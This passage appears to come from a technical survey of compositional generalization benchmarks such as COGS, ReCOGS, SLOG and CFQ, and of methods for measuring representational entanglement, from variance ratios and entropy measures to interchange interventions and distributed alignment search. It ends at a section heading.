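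The average compositional degree in ReaCT is 0.81, compared with 0.50 in CoGnition, 0.39 in COGS and 0.27 in CFQ. ReaCT also has 638 sequences of three parts of speech that never occur in its training data, while none of the other three has more than 38. But its parts are less well controlled, because a familiar word can have an unfamiliar sense and Zheng and Lapata did not filter for that. The last filter also selects sentences on which Transformers are unsure, so a Transformer's low score on ReaCT is partly due to how the test was made, and comparisons between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

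### When a zero has another cause

All the models in Zheng and Lapata's *COGS* results, including their own, score 0 on sentences where a modifier seen only on objects in training appears on a subject. Zheng and Lapata trace this failure, which looks like one of recombination, to the order of predicates in the output. *COGS* sorts the clauses of each output formula by word position, so the formula for "Noah ate the cake on the plate" has `eat.agent` and `eat.theme` before `cake.nmod.on`, the clause for the prepositional phrase. In training the verb's clauses always come first, but the formula for "The cake on the table burned" has to begin with `cake.nmod.on`.

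Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, found that 0% of ordinary models' outputs put the modifier first. This result is not evidence of entanglement, because a network could represent the relation between "cake" and "table" perfectly and still get all of these sentences wrong.

Wu and colleagues looked for other incidental details that affect scores. A variable such as `x_3` takes up three output tokens, two of which are always the same. In training, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, compared with 4,279 times for the most common name, "Emma", which biases the decoder against names. Deleting the two redundant tokens raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on parsing names as objects when those names had appeared only in isolation in training.

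Deeper nesting has a different problem. It makes sentences longer, so the formulas contain position numbers that never occurred in training, and the network's vectors for those numbers are still random. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples to make longer sequences without deeper nesting. Adding up to 3,072 of these raised accuracy on deep nesting well above the best published results. Kim and Linzen had doubted that unfamiliar numbers were the main problem, since only 0.5% of the errors on deep nesting had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the output stopped too early. But a network that was never trained on such long outputs would also be expected to stop early.

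Wu and colleagues attribute the failure on modified subjects mostly to position numbers, since training associates modifiers only with high ones. Their results suggest that this is only part of the cause. When they moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence, which gives modifiers low numbers but leaves subjects unmodified, the Transformer's accuracy rose from 0 to 19%. It reached 83% only when they added phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects, with the modifier labeled the same way as a prepositional phrase. Those examples give modifiers low numbers, but they also show the model that subjects can have modifiers.

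Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the real issue is this missing information. The *COGS* training data are equally consistent with a language in which any noun can take a prepositional phrase and one in which only objects can. Real languages have such restrictions. For example, English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Two factors, grammatical role (subject or object) and modification (modified or unmodified), give four combinations. The training data contain three of them and don't determine whether the fourth, a modified subject, exists.

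When Jabbar and colleagues added subjects with modifiers beginning with "beside" to the training data, while keeping "in" and "on" only in objects' modifiers, accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4% to 87%. They also ran the reverse experiment on a lexical task that models normally pass. A small Transformer that had seen the name "Paula" only in isolation parsed it correctly as a subject 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to 22% when they removed every name from subject position in training, and to 3% when they instead gave the isolated "Paula" a meaning in the form used for verbs.

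The case against them is that people seem to manage without this evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky, adults learned a small artificial language in which only objects had adjectives, and they produced subjects with adjectives significantly more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already know a language, whereas a network trained from scratch has only its training data. Whichever side is right about people, a network could fail this task because it learned a reasonable but unintended rule from its training data, so the task is a poor test of the entanglement hypothesis.

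*ReCOGS*, Wu and colleagues' revised benchmark, removes the redundant tokens, adds long examples and some fronted objects, and replaces position numbers with random ones. Its scoring ignores the order of clauses and accepts any consistent renumbering. Accuracy is no longer zero on any task, but the Transformer averaged only 4.5% on modified subjects. Accuracy rose when Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, so the original numbering had made other parts of *COGS* too easy.

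### Words the model already knows

A test can also overestimate a model's ability to generalize if the combinations meant to be new appeared in its pretraining data. *COGS* relies on "hedgehog" never being an object in training, but a pretrained model such as T5 was almost certainly pretrained on sentences in which it is. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced the reserved words with strings like "bahufowu" that do not occur in T5's pretraining data. Accuracy on the generalization set fell from 83% to 64–69%. When they instead gave each reserved word a new vector in the model's vocabulary, accuracy fell to 6–32%.

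Some of that drop comes from the strangeness of the words rather than from recombination. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues also tested the new words in the same positions as in training.

| Form of the reserved words | Familiar position | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New vectors, random start | 79% | 37% |
| New vectors, other starts | 38–40% | 7% |

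(The right-hand column covers only the lexical types.) With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new positions than in familiar ones, so its lower score seems to come from difficulty with odd words rather than with new combinations. With new vectors, it did much worse in new positions than in familiar ones, which is a failure to recombine. Pretraining seems to cause this failure. A smaller T5 with new vectors scored 75% on the whole generalization set without pretraining and 28% after full pretraining.

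*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found the same pattern on other datasets, where replacing the words badly hurt pretrained models but did not affect models without pretraining. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues report a related problem with tests of models that match images with text, which is that some of the pairings counted as new already occur in the training data.

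Pretraining is less of a problem for structural tests, and Jabbar and colleagues even recommend it, since a pretrained model has already learned that subjects can have modifiers. However, the pretraining data must not include the formulas themselves. T5 meets this condition because it is older than *COGS*. More recent models may well have been trained on the benchmark.

### Which test to use

| Question about the model | Suitable test |
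|---|---|
| Can it use a known word in a new role? | Lexical types of *COGS* or *ReCOGS*, with invented words if the model is pretrained |
| Can it combine or nest known structures in new ways? | *SLOG*, or *ReCOGS* for nesting depth |
| Does accuracy fall steadily as combinations become less familiar? | CFQ, with splits of increasing compound divergence |
| Does it handle the same phrase equally well in different contexts? | CoGnition |
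| How many examples of a combination does it need? | SMCalFlow-CS |
| Does an improvement carry over to natural text? | ReaCT |

Most models now do too well on the lexical types for these tests to distinguish between them. In the 2025 experiments by Jabbar and colleagues, a small Transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on new uses of names in *COGS* and 92% in *ReCOGS*. On modified subjects, the same network scored 0% in *COGS* and 1% in *ReCOGS*, while a fine-tuned T5 scored 76% in *ReCOGS*.

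Models have much more room to improve on *SLOG* and CFQ. Small Transformers that Conklin and Smith (2024) trained from scratch for *Representations as Language* scored 27.8% on *SLOG* and 7.6% on the second MCD split of CFQ. In 2026, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* still treated *SLOG* as the standard test of structural generalization. These scores are weak evidence of how the largest current language models would perform, since those models are far more capable than T5.

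To test for entanglement, a researcher also has to know which factors each sentence contains. Rules generated the sentences in *COGS*, *SLOG* and CFQ, so the researcher can get the factors from those rules. ReaCT has no such record, so someone would have to annotate its sentences first.

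## Measuring entanglement from the spread of hidden states

A researcher runs the trained model on test sentences with known factors, records its hidden states and sees how those states change with each factor. The methods come from research on images, where a program can draw every picture from a list of factor values.

### Measures made for images

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, reasoned that if one unit stores an object's colour, its activation should be the same in every picture with that colour. Their measure, which later papers call the FactorVAE score, has four steps:

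1. Choose a factor, fix its value, and generate a batch of pictures in which all the other factors vary at random. (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used batches of 64.)
2. Divide each unit's activations by that unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset, which makes units with different ranges comparable.
3. Find the unit that varies least within the batch.
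4. After many batches, pair each unit with the factor that most often had a fixed value when that unit varied least. The score is how often this pairing gives the right factor.

A perfectly disentangled network scores 100%. According to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), random guessing among M factors scores 1/M. Kim and Mnih had found that a network could ignore the orientation of shapes and still get a perfect score on an earlier measure.

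Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, based their measure on entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. The mutual information I(z; v) between a unit z and a factor v is the amount by which knowing the unit's activation reduces the uncertainty about the factor. For each factor, find the two units with the most mutual information, z₁ and z₂, and compute

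(I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)) / H(v)

where H(v) is the entropy of the factor. The average over all factors is the mutual information gap. It is 1 if each factor has one unit that determines it and the other units carry no information about it.

Eastwood and Williams proposed a third approach in 2018, called DCI for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the units and records how much each unit contributes to each prediction. The results form a matrix with a row for every unit and a column for every factor. *DCI-ES* (2022) explains that disentanglement concerns how many factors each unit captures, completeness concerns how many units it takes to capture each factor, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* explains that disentanglement is calculated from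 the entropies of the rows and completeness from those of the columns. A row has low entropy if its unit matters for only one factor.

In the earlier worked example, a linear readout decodes the unseen combination correctly from Code 1, (A + B, A − B), but not from Code 2, (A + B − AB, A − B). Code 2 nevertheless gets the better score on the mutual information gap. When all four combinations are equally common, each unit in Code 1 removes half of the uncertainty about A and half of the uncertainty about B, so the gap is 0. In Code 2, the second unit does the same, but the first removes only 31% of the uncertainty about each, so the gap is 0.19.

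Code 1 gets the lowest possible DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness because both units contribute equally to both factors, but its informativeness score is perfect. Both codes have FactorVAE scores at chance. All three measures detect whether units mix factors, but a linear readout can undo this mixing. Chen and colleagues designed their measure to give rotated codes low scores, which makes it a poor guide to whether a readout will work on new combinations.

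Language also violates the assumptions behind these measures. Kim and Mnih concede that their definition of disentanglement allows neither correlated factors nor hierarchies of factors, and sentences have both. The verb "drink" makes some objects much more likely than others, and a relative clause has its own verb and arguments. A sentence also has no fixed list of factors, whereas one image dataset that Chen and colleagues used has four factors to recover: size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Even in *COGS*, where rules generate every sentence, a researcher cannot fix the verb and vary everything else, because some verbs, such as "sleep", take no object. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, observe that the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

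### The variance ratio

Zheng and Lapata adapted Kim and Mnih's idea to language with two simplifications. They treated the output symbols as the factor of interest, so they did not need to list everything in the sentence. They also did not search for the units that store this factor, because the architecture determines which hidden state the model uses to predict each symbol. If a model has to predict `on` in hundreds of formulas, the hidden states it uses to do so should be much the same in all of them.

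Let v be the last hidden state before the softmax that chooses the next symbol, with d units v₁ to v_d. Let y stand for a predicate and e for an example in which it occurs. Then

V_intra = (1/d) Σᵢ E_y[Var_e(vᵢ)]

V_inter = (1/d) Σᵢ Var_y[E_e(vᵢ)]

R = V_intra / V_inter

The intra-class variance, V_intra, is how much a predicate's hidden state varies between examples, averaged over predicates and weighted by their frequency. It would be zero if context had no effect. The inter-class variance, V_inter, is how far apart the average hidden states of different predicates are. Dividing V_intra by V_inter stops a model from looking disentangled just because all its activations are small.

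A standard identity splits the total variance of grouped data into these two quantities, the average variance within groups and the variance between the group averages. R / (1 + R) is therefore the share of the total variance that the choice of predicate does not explain, though this is exact only if both terms weight the predicates equally. For a ratio of 0.63, the share is about 39%.

Zheng and Lapata compared a standard Transformer with Dangle, their model that re-encodes the source at every output step. On CFQ both models used a pretrained encoder.

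| Data | Model | Intra-class | Inter-class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COGS*, training | Transformer | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| *COGS*, training | Dangle | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| *COGS*, test | Transformer | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| *COGS*, test | Dangle | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| CFQ, training | Transformer | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| CFQ, training | Dangle | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| CFQ, test | Transformer | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
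| CFQ, test | Dangle | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Dangle has the lower ratio in all four comparisons, and every ratio is higher on the test data than on the training data, as the entanglement hypothesis predicts. But the Transformer's ratio on *COGS* rose from 0.37 to 0.63 mostly because the hidden states for different predicates moved closer together on new sentences, which reduced the inter-class variance by about 31%. Greater variation with context raised the intra-class variance by about 17%. Dangle's ratio on *COGS* rose by nearly the same proportion as the Transformer's.

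Zheng and Lapata also plotted the hidden states for "in", "on" and "beside" using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. They trained the Transformer and Dangle on *COGS* sentences with up to four levels of nested prepositional phrases and tested them on five levels. The Transformer's hidden states for each preposition were more scattered than Dangle's in training. On the test sentences, the three prepositions could still be distinguished in Dangle's hidden states but not in the Transformer's.

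### Checking the ratio on known codes

The sum of the variances of all the units is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. Rotating the vectors doesn't change any distances, so it doesn't change the ratio. The ratio therefore doesn't detect unit mixing, unlike the measures for images. In the small codes, the classes are the two values of A, and B is the context. These codes show that the ratio does respond to context dependence but doesn't distinguish harmless context dependence from harmful.

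| Code | Ratio on the three seen combinations | Ratio on all four | Unseen case decoded correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 0.53 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Code 1: (A + B, A − B) | 0.53 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Code 2: (A + B − AB, A − B) | 0.30 | 1.5 | No |

The code (A, B) is not entangled, since it stores each factor in its own unit, but its ratio is still 1.0 because the vector as a whole changes when B does. A low ratio therefore requires that the hidden state contain little besides the factor in question. This requirement is reasonable for a state that only has to predict the next symbol, but not for the source encodings, which have to store many things at once.

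Code 2 has the lowest ratio when it is computed over the three seen combinations, but the highest when it is computed over all four. The ratio on the training data could therefore be misleading, so Zheng and Lapata were right to report it on test data too.

Over all four combinations, the intra-class variance is 1.0 in Code 1, all from B, and 1.5 in Code 2, with 1.0 from B and 0.5 from the interaction AB. The ratio combines these two sources, but a two-way analysis of variance would separate them. The analysis requires labels for both factors and hidden states for every combination, which a dataset like *COGS* could provide for many pairs of factors.

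A different problem is that the hidden states feed into the layer that picks the symbol, so a model can predict `on` correctly only if the hidden state lies in the region that this layer assigns to `on`. Correct predictions may therefore produce tight clusters rather than result from them. Suppose two equally common predicates have hidden states of +1 and −1, regardless of context. If the model confuses them in 10% of cases, and the hidden state then takes the other predicate's value, the intra-class variance is 0.36 and the inter-class variance is 0.64. The ratio is 0.56, nearly as high as the Transformer's on the *COGS* test set. Halving the errors would lower it to 0.23.

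A high ratio on test data could therefore simply reflect the model's mistakes. Mistakes are less likely to explain the difference on the training data, where both models should predict nearly every symbol correctly. A fairer comparison on test data would include only symbols that both models predict correctly.

The two models also differ in what comes before the output layer. On COGS, the Transformer's hidden states come from a two-layer decoder, whereas Dangle's come from a four-layer encoder that reads the source and the partial output together. On CFQ, the Transformer's come from a small decoder trained from scratch, and Dangle's from the pretrained encoder itself. This difference might explain some of the large gap on CFQ, 0.30 against 0.08. Neither number measures entanglement in the shared source encodings, where it is supposed to arise, and the quality of a decoder's predictions doesn't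 necessarily reflect how entangled those encodings are.

### Measures based on entropy

Conklin and Smith examined the encoder's hidden states directly. Their small Transformers, trained on *SLOG* and the second MCD split of CFQ, had two encoder layers, one decoder layer and hidden states of 64, 128 or 256 units. Their measures take any set of labels for the input tokens, such as the words themselves, their parts of speech, or bigrams, meaning a word together with its neighbour. The calculation goes as follows:

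1. Run the encoder on every sentence and collect the hidden states of all the tokens.
2. For each unit, divide the range between its lowest and highest activation into N bins of equal width, and find the proportion p of tokens in each bin.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p log p, and divide it by log N. The result is 1 if the tokens are spread evenly over the bins and 0 if they are all in one bin. The average over units is called information.
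4. Repeat this for the tokens with one particular label, such as all occurrences of "film". The average over labels is called variation.
5. Subtract variation from information to get regularity, which is how much the label reveals about the hidden state.
6. To get disentanglement, compare the distribution for one label with the distribution for all the other labels, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the entropy of an equal mixture of the two distributions minus the average of their separate entropies. In bits, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common. Average the result over units and labels.

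Suppose that a single unit has four bins, and that "cat" and "dog" occur four times each.

| Bins for "cat" | Bins for "dog" | Information | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Variation is the same in the first two rows because each word occupies two bins in both. Disentanglement drops from 1 to 0.5 because the words now share a bin. When the labels are words, variation measures context dependence, while disentanglement measures how little the words overlap. Conklin (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*, defines variation as a one-to-many relation, in which one word has many representations, and entanglement as a many-to-one relation, in which many words share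 a representation. By this definition, a model could be highly context-dependent but hardly entangled, so Conklin's entanglement is not quite the same as unit mixing, context dependence or interaction.

Because the calculation treats each unit separately, the result can depend on how the code is rotated. Suppose "cat" has the vectors (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and "dog" has (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). A linear readout can separate the two words, since the second number is larger than the first only for "cat". But on either unit alone, the words share two of their three values, and the disentanglement is 0.33. A rotation that puts the difference of the two numbers in one unit and their sum in the other raises it to 0.5. Conklin and Smith describe their estimate of entropy as invariant to linear transformations, but this is true of stretching or shrinking a unit's range, not of rotation.

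### What Conklin and Smith found

In the middle-sized models trained on CFQ, information was 0.953. Variation for words was 0.900, which means that on a typical unit the occurrences of one word were spread almost as widely as all the tokens in the dataset. Disentanglement was 0.20 for words, 0.07 for parts of speech and 0.24 for bigrams. These models did very badly on the generalization set, so a supporter of the entanglement hypothesis could cite them as an example.

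The course of training fits the hypothesis less well. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models learned to fit the training data, and words and parts of speech became more disentangled. Across 100 runs on *SLOG*, greater disentanglement was associated with lower training loss early on (correlations as strong as −0.58 for words and −0.71 for parts of speech), but these correlations had disappeared by about step 600. On CFQ, accuracy on the generalization set began to improve only about 10,000 steps after the models had mastered the training data. As it improved, bigrams became more regular, but individual words became less so, meaning that their representations depended more on context.

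Conklin and Smith then compared ten runs of the same model to see which generalized best. Runs with higher bigram disentanglement tended to have higher accuracy on CFQ's generalization set (r = 0.65, p = 0.04), as did runs with higher bigram regularity (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). They suggest that a word may be easier for the decoder to interpret in a new context if its hidden states form tight, separate clusters for different contexts.

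Ten runs are too few to settle much. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.65 runs from 0.03 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be negligible or nearly perfect. The p-value is also hard to interpret, because Conklin and Smith reported the results with the clearest effect on performance. Variation, regularity and disentanglement for three kinds of label give nine possible correlations. If these were independent and none of them were real, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. (They are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

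The runs also differed very little in accuracy. The reported confidence interval of ±0.4 implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so the correlation is based on small differences between models that all fail on more than 90% of the test. The experiment is worth repeating with more runs. About 29 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, which seems feasible given the 100 runs on *SLOG*.

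Even a well-replicated correlation would be ambiguous. A network that had memorized an unrelated vector for every bigram could also have very high bigram disentanglement, but its readout would have no basis for decoding a new bigram. Conklin and Smith computed these measures on the training set, where the new combinations don't occur, so the measures may miss the interaction that causes the errors, as with the three seen cases of Code 2.

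The comparison between model sizes fits Zheng and Lapata's argument less well. Larger models were more entangled for words and parts of speech than smaller ones, but they generalized better on both datasets. Size has many other effects, so the larger models may have succeeded despite their greater entanglement. But the result rules out using word-level disentanglement to predict which of two models of different sizes will generalize better. The larger models did have more disentangled bigrams, which is consistent with the result across runs.

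### Conklin's extensions

In an experiment in Conklin's thesis, two small networks learn a code for communicating. One network receives a meaning made of a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 options for each, and encodes it in up to six letters. The other has to recover the meaning from the letters. Entanglement here is the degree to which two roles, such as subject and verb, affect the same positions in the message. This is unit mixing, with positions in place of units. Entanglement is 0 for a perfectly regular code and 1 for a random one.

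| Network size | Entanglement | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.54 | 73% |
| Medium | 0.60 | 82% |
| Large | 0.80 | 81% |

The test combinations came from a version of the method Keysers and colleagues used to build the MCD splits. The largest networks had by far the most entangled codes but did about as well as the medium ones. Early in training, more regular codes generalized better, but the relationship faded once the codes were regular enough for the task. As with Code 1, unit mixing did not prevent recombination.

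The thesis also replaces binning with soft entropy, because binning every unit takes too much memory in large models. This method scales each hidden state to length 1, so that all of them lie on a sphere, and scatters random reference points over the sphere (Conklin mostly used 50). Each hidden state then assigns weights to the reference points, which add up to one and are largest for the closest points. Averaging these weights over all the hidden states gives a single distribution, whose entropy measures how evenly the states cover the sphere. Because the method uses all the units together, it can distinguish "cat" from "dog" even when they overlap on every unit. However, it ignores the lengths of the vectors, so it would miss a factor that affected only length.

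Conklin applied soft entropy to BERT, a pretrained encoder, and to the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Words became disentangled early in BERT's training and then grew more entangled, while two- and three-word sequences became more disentangled, much as in the small models. These sequences were also more disentangled in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones.

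To test whether entanglement affects performance, Conklin used 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting point, each fine-tuned five times on standard language tasks. The disentanglement of words before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with later accuracy on judging entailment (r = −0.02) or sentiment (r = −0.04). For word sequences, more disentanglement went with slightly better accuracy on entailment (r = 0.16) and slightly worse accuracy on sentiment (r = −0.20). The proportion of information that depended on context was a better predictor of accuracy on entailment (r = 0.41). The p-values for these correlations overstate the certainty, because they correspond to a sample of 125 models when there were only 25 distinct sets of representations. The tasks don't specifically test new combinations, but the results show that disentanglement by this measure isn't a general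 sign of a better model.

### Choosing a layer, labels and a measure

A researcher who wants to test Zheng and Lapata's explanation should measure the encoder's final hidden states, which all the output symbols share. The states just before the output layer are a useful comparison. If entanglement is high in both places, the decoder has not separated the factors. If it is high only before the output layer, the decoder may be the cause. In a model with no separate encoder, the researcher has to choose among many layers and should report all of them, because picking the layer that correlates best with accuracy risks the same problem as picking the clearest of nine correlations.

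The labels determine what counts as context. If the labels are words, a change in a word's grammatical role adds to the variation, even though the model needs to represent that role, whereas the same change may count as useful structure if the labels are bigrams. The safest labels are the factors that the test recombines. If the test puts "hedgehog" in object position for the first time, the labels should be the word's identity and its grammatical role, and the hidden states should include the new combination.

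| Sense of entanglement | Measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit mixing | FactorVAE score, mutual information gap, DCI | A linear readout can undo unit mixing |
| Context dependence | Variance ratio, variation | Both rise even if the other factors are stored separately |
| Overlap between labels | Jensen-Shannon disentanglement | Memorized combinations can also score well |
| Interaction between factors | Parallelism score, cross-condition generalization performance, two-way analysis of variance | They need hidden states for the missing combinations |

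Measures of interaction are the most relevant for predicting errors on new combinations, because an interaction made the readout fail in Code 2. The published results for sequence-to-sequence models, however, mostly concern context dependence and overlap. Even a strong interaction would matter only if it affected the part of the hidden state that the rest of the model uses. Finding that part requires changing the state and observing the output.

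## Measuring entanglement by swapping parts of a model's state

A classifier may decode a factor from a part of the hidden state that the model never uses. Suppose a network stores a factor in two units, but its later layers use only the first. A classifier trained on the second unit can decode the factor perfectly, even though neither that unit's value nor its entanglement can affect the output.

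Hidden states contain redundant copies of this kind. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, studied BERT's encodings of short biographies covering two genders and 28 professions. They looked for a gender subspace, a small set of directions that carries gender information. One method was to take the directions that an ordinary linear classifier relies on. Another was LEACE, which is designed to find directions whose removal prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept.

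Either set of directions predicted gender as accurately as the full encoding. After the researchers removed the classifier's directions, however, a new classifier could still recover a good deal of information about gender from the rest. Removing LEACE's directions left almost none. The two methods had found different subspaces, and someone using only one method could have mistaken its subspace for the only representation of gender.

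Naowarat and colleagues describe a subspace with four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy at predicting the concept from inside the subspace | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy at predicting the concept from outside it | Low |
| Purity | Error rate at predicting another concept from inside | High |
| Interference | Error rate at predicting another concept from outside | Low |

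In HuBERT, a speech model, several methods found a subspace for speech sounds that was separate from the speaker's identity. None found a subspace that contained the information about speakers who were not in the data used to fit it. The four scores would suit the encoder of a sequence-to-sequence model because they don't require generated output, but they measure only what a classifier can decode.

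### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests which information in the hidden state the model uses. A researcher runs the model on one input (the base) and on a second input (the source), then runs the base again with part of the hidden state replaced by its value from the source run. If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, the replaced part carries the factor.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, and adding 30 and 47 does not. If some part of the hidden state stores the carried digit, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. This method has an advantage over adding noise or setting units to zero because it uses values the model actually produces.

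Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a test based on facts that language models have learned about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The test measures whether a method can find a feature, meaning some part of the hidden state, that controls one attribute without affecting the others.

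Given "Paris is in the continent of", the model answers "Europe". The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", records the continent feature at the city's name, and replaces Paris's value with Tokyo's in the first run. If the answer becomes "Asia", the feature controls the continent. The researcher then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the feature does not also control the language.

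Two rates summarize many such swaps. For an attribute A,

Cause(A) = share of swaps that change A to the source's value

Iso(A) = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Iso(A)) / 2

Suppose swapping the continent feature changes the continent correctly in 60% of cases. The swap leaves the country unchanged in 70%, the language in 90%, the latitude and longitude in 95% each, and the time zone in 60%. Iso is then (70 + 90 + 95 + 95 + 60) / 5 = 82%, and the Disentangle score is (60 + 82) / 2 = 71%.

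The scale is easy to misread because a swap that has no effect scores 50, the average of a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 100. A score of 60 is therefore only 10 points above this baseline.

### Searching for the right directions

Distributed alignment search learns which part of the state to swap. It looks for k perpendicular directions, which form the rows of a matrix R, and replaces only the base state's coordinates along them:

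h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

Training adjusts R until the swap makes the model output the source's value of the attribute, while the model stays frozen. This objective rewards only Cause, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also penalizes R whenever a swap changes another attribute.

Code 1 from the earlier example, (A + B, A − B), shows why it helps to search over directions and not just units. Suppose the base is the case where A is +1 and B is −1, with the vector (0, 2), and the source is the opposite case, with the vector (0, −2). Swapping the first unit changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both factors. Swapping the coordinate along the diagonal (1, 1) changes only A. It gives (−2, 0), which is Code 1's vector for the unseen combination (−1, −1), and the readouts decode it correctly.

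No swap can succeed in Code 2, where the readouts fail on that combination, because both readouts depend only on the second unit and no value of that unit decodes as −1 for both A and B. The swap test detects this fault using two combinations from training, whereas the variance ratio made Code 2 look the least entangled on the same data.

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama2-7B, a decoder-only language model with 32 layers. They tried each method at every layer and reported its best Disentangle score as a percentage.

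| What the method swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components, the directions of greatest variance | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions a linear classifier needs | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected units | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected units, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
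| Directions from the multi-task search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Swapping the directions a classifier needs scored about the same as a swap with no effect would, so those directions were a poor guide to what the model uses. The multi-task search beat the best selection of units by 6 to 12 points, even though its features used only about 4% of the hidden state's dimensions. This suggests that Llama2-7B stores attributes along directions that span multiple units.

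Some attributes remained entangled under every method. A swap that changed a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude changed together too. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause is probably the model rather than any one method.

The link between country and language may not be a fault, since people in a city that moved to Japan probably would speak Japanese. Latitude and longitude are a better candidate for real entanglement. According to Huang and colleagues, they are less correlated than pairs such as country and continent, although both are expressed as the same kind of number. Language and continent, by contrast, could be separated.

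Separation also grew with depth. With the multi-task search, swapping the country feature changed the country fairly reliably from layer 8 onwards, but Iso was only about 0.5 at layer 8. By layer 16, Iso had reached 0.8 and the Disentangle score was at its highest. Measuring only an early layer would therefore make the model seem far more entangled than it is by the time it answers.

### Newer searches

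In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to take a description such as "the country of a city" and choose which tokens and directions to swap. They compared this method with the multi-task search on Llama3-8B.

| Entity type | Multi-task search, Cause / Iso | HyperDAS, Cause / Iso |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
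| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |
| **Disentangle, all types** | **76.0** | **84.7** |

Most of the gain came from cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, HyperDAS still changed the intended attribute only about half the time, and its high Iso score raises its average. A variant that had to treat base and source alike and learn all the entity types together had a Cause score of only 2–22% but still scored 54.8 overall. Latitude and longitude remained a problem because HyperDAS chose nearly the same directions for both.

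A more powerful search can also score well by steering the model instead of finding structure the model already has. During training, HyperDAS could blend hidden states from several tokens. Sun and colleagues found that one version scored about 94% on occupations with blending but failed completely when each base token had to take its value from a single source token. They added constraints to discourage blending but acknowledge that false positives are still possible.

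The multi-task search scored 60–66 on Llama2-7B and 76 on Llama3-8B. The newer model might be less entangled, but the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the layers searched.

On other tasks, the *MIB* benchmark also found distributed alignment search to be the best method overall. In one test, the researchers looked for the variable that stores the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice science question. Averaged over layers, swaps in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, had the predicted effect 76% of the time with distributed alignment search, 63% with selected units and 54% with features from sparse autoencoders. For the carried digit in addition, the rate in the same model was only 31–33% with all three methods. Either Gemma-2-2B doesn't carry digits in the way the researchers supposed, or these methods can't find where it does.

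### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

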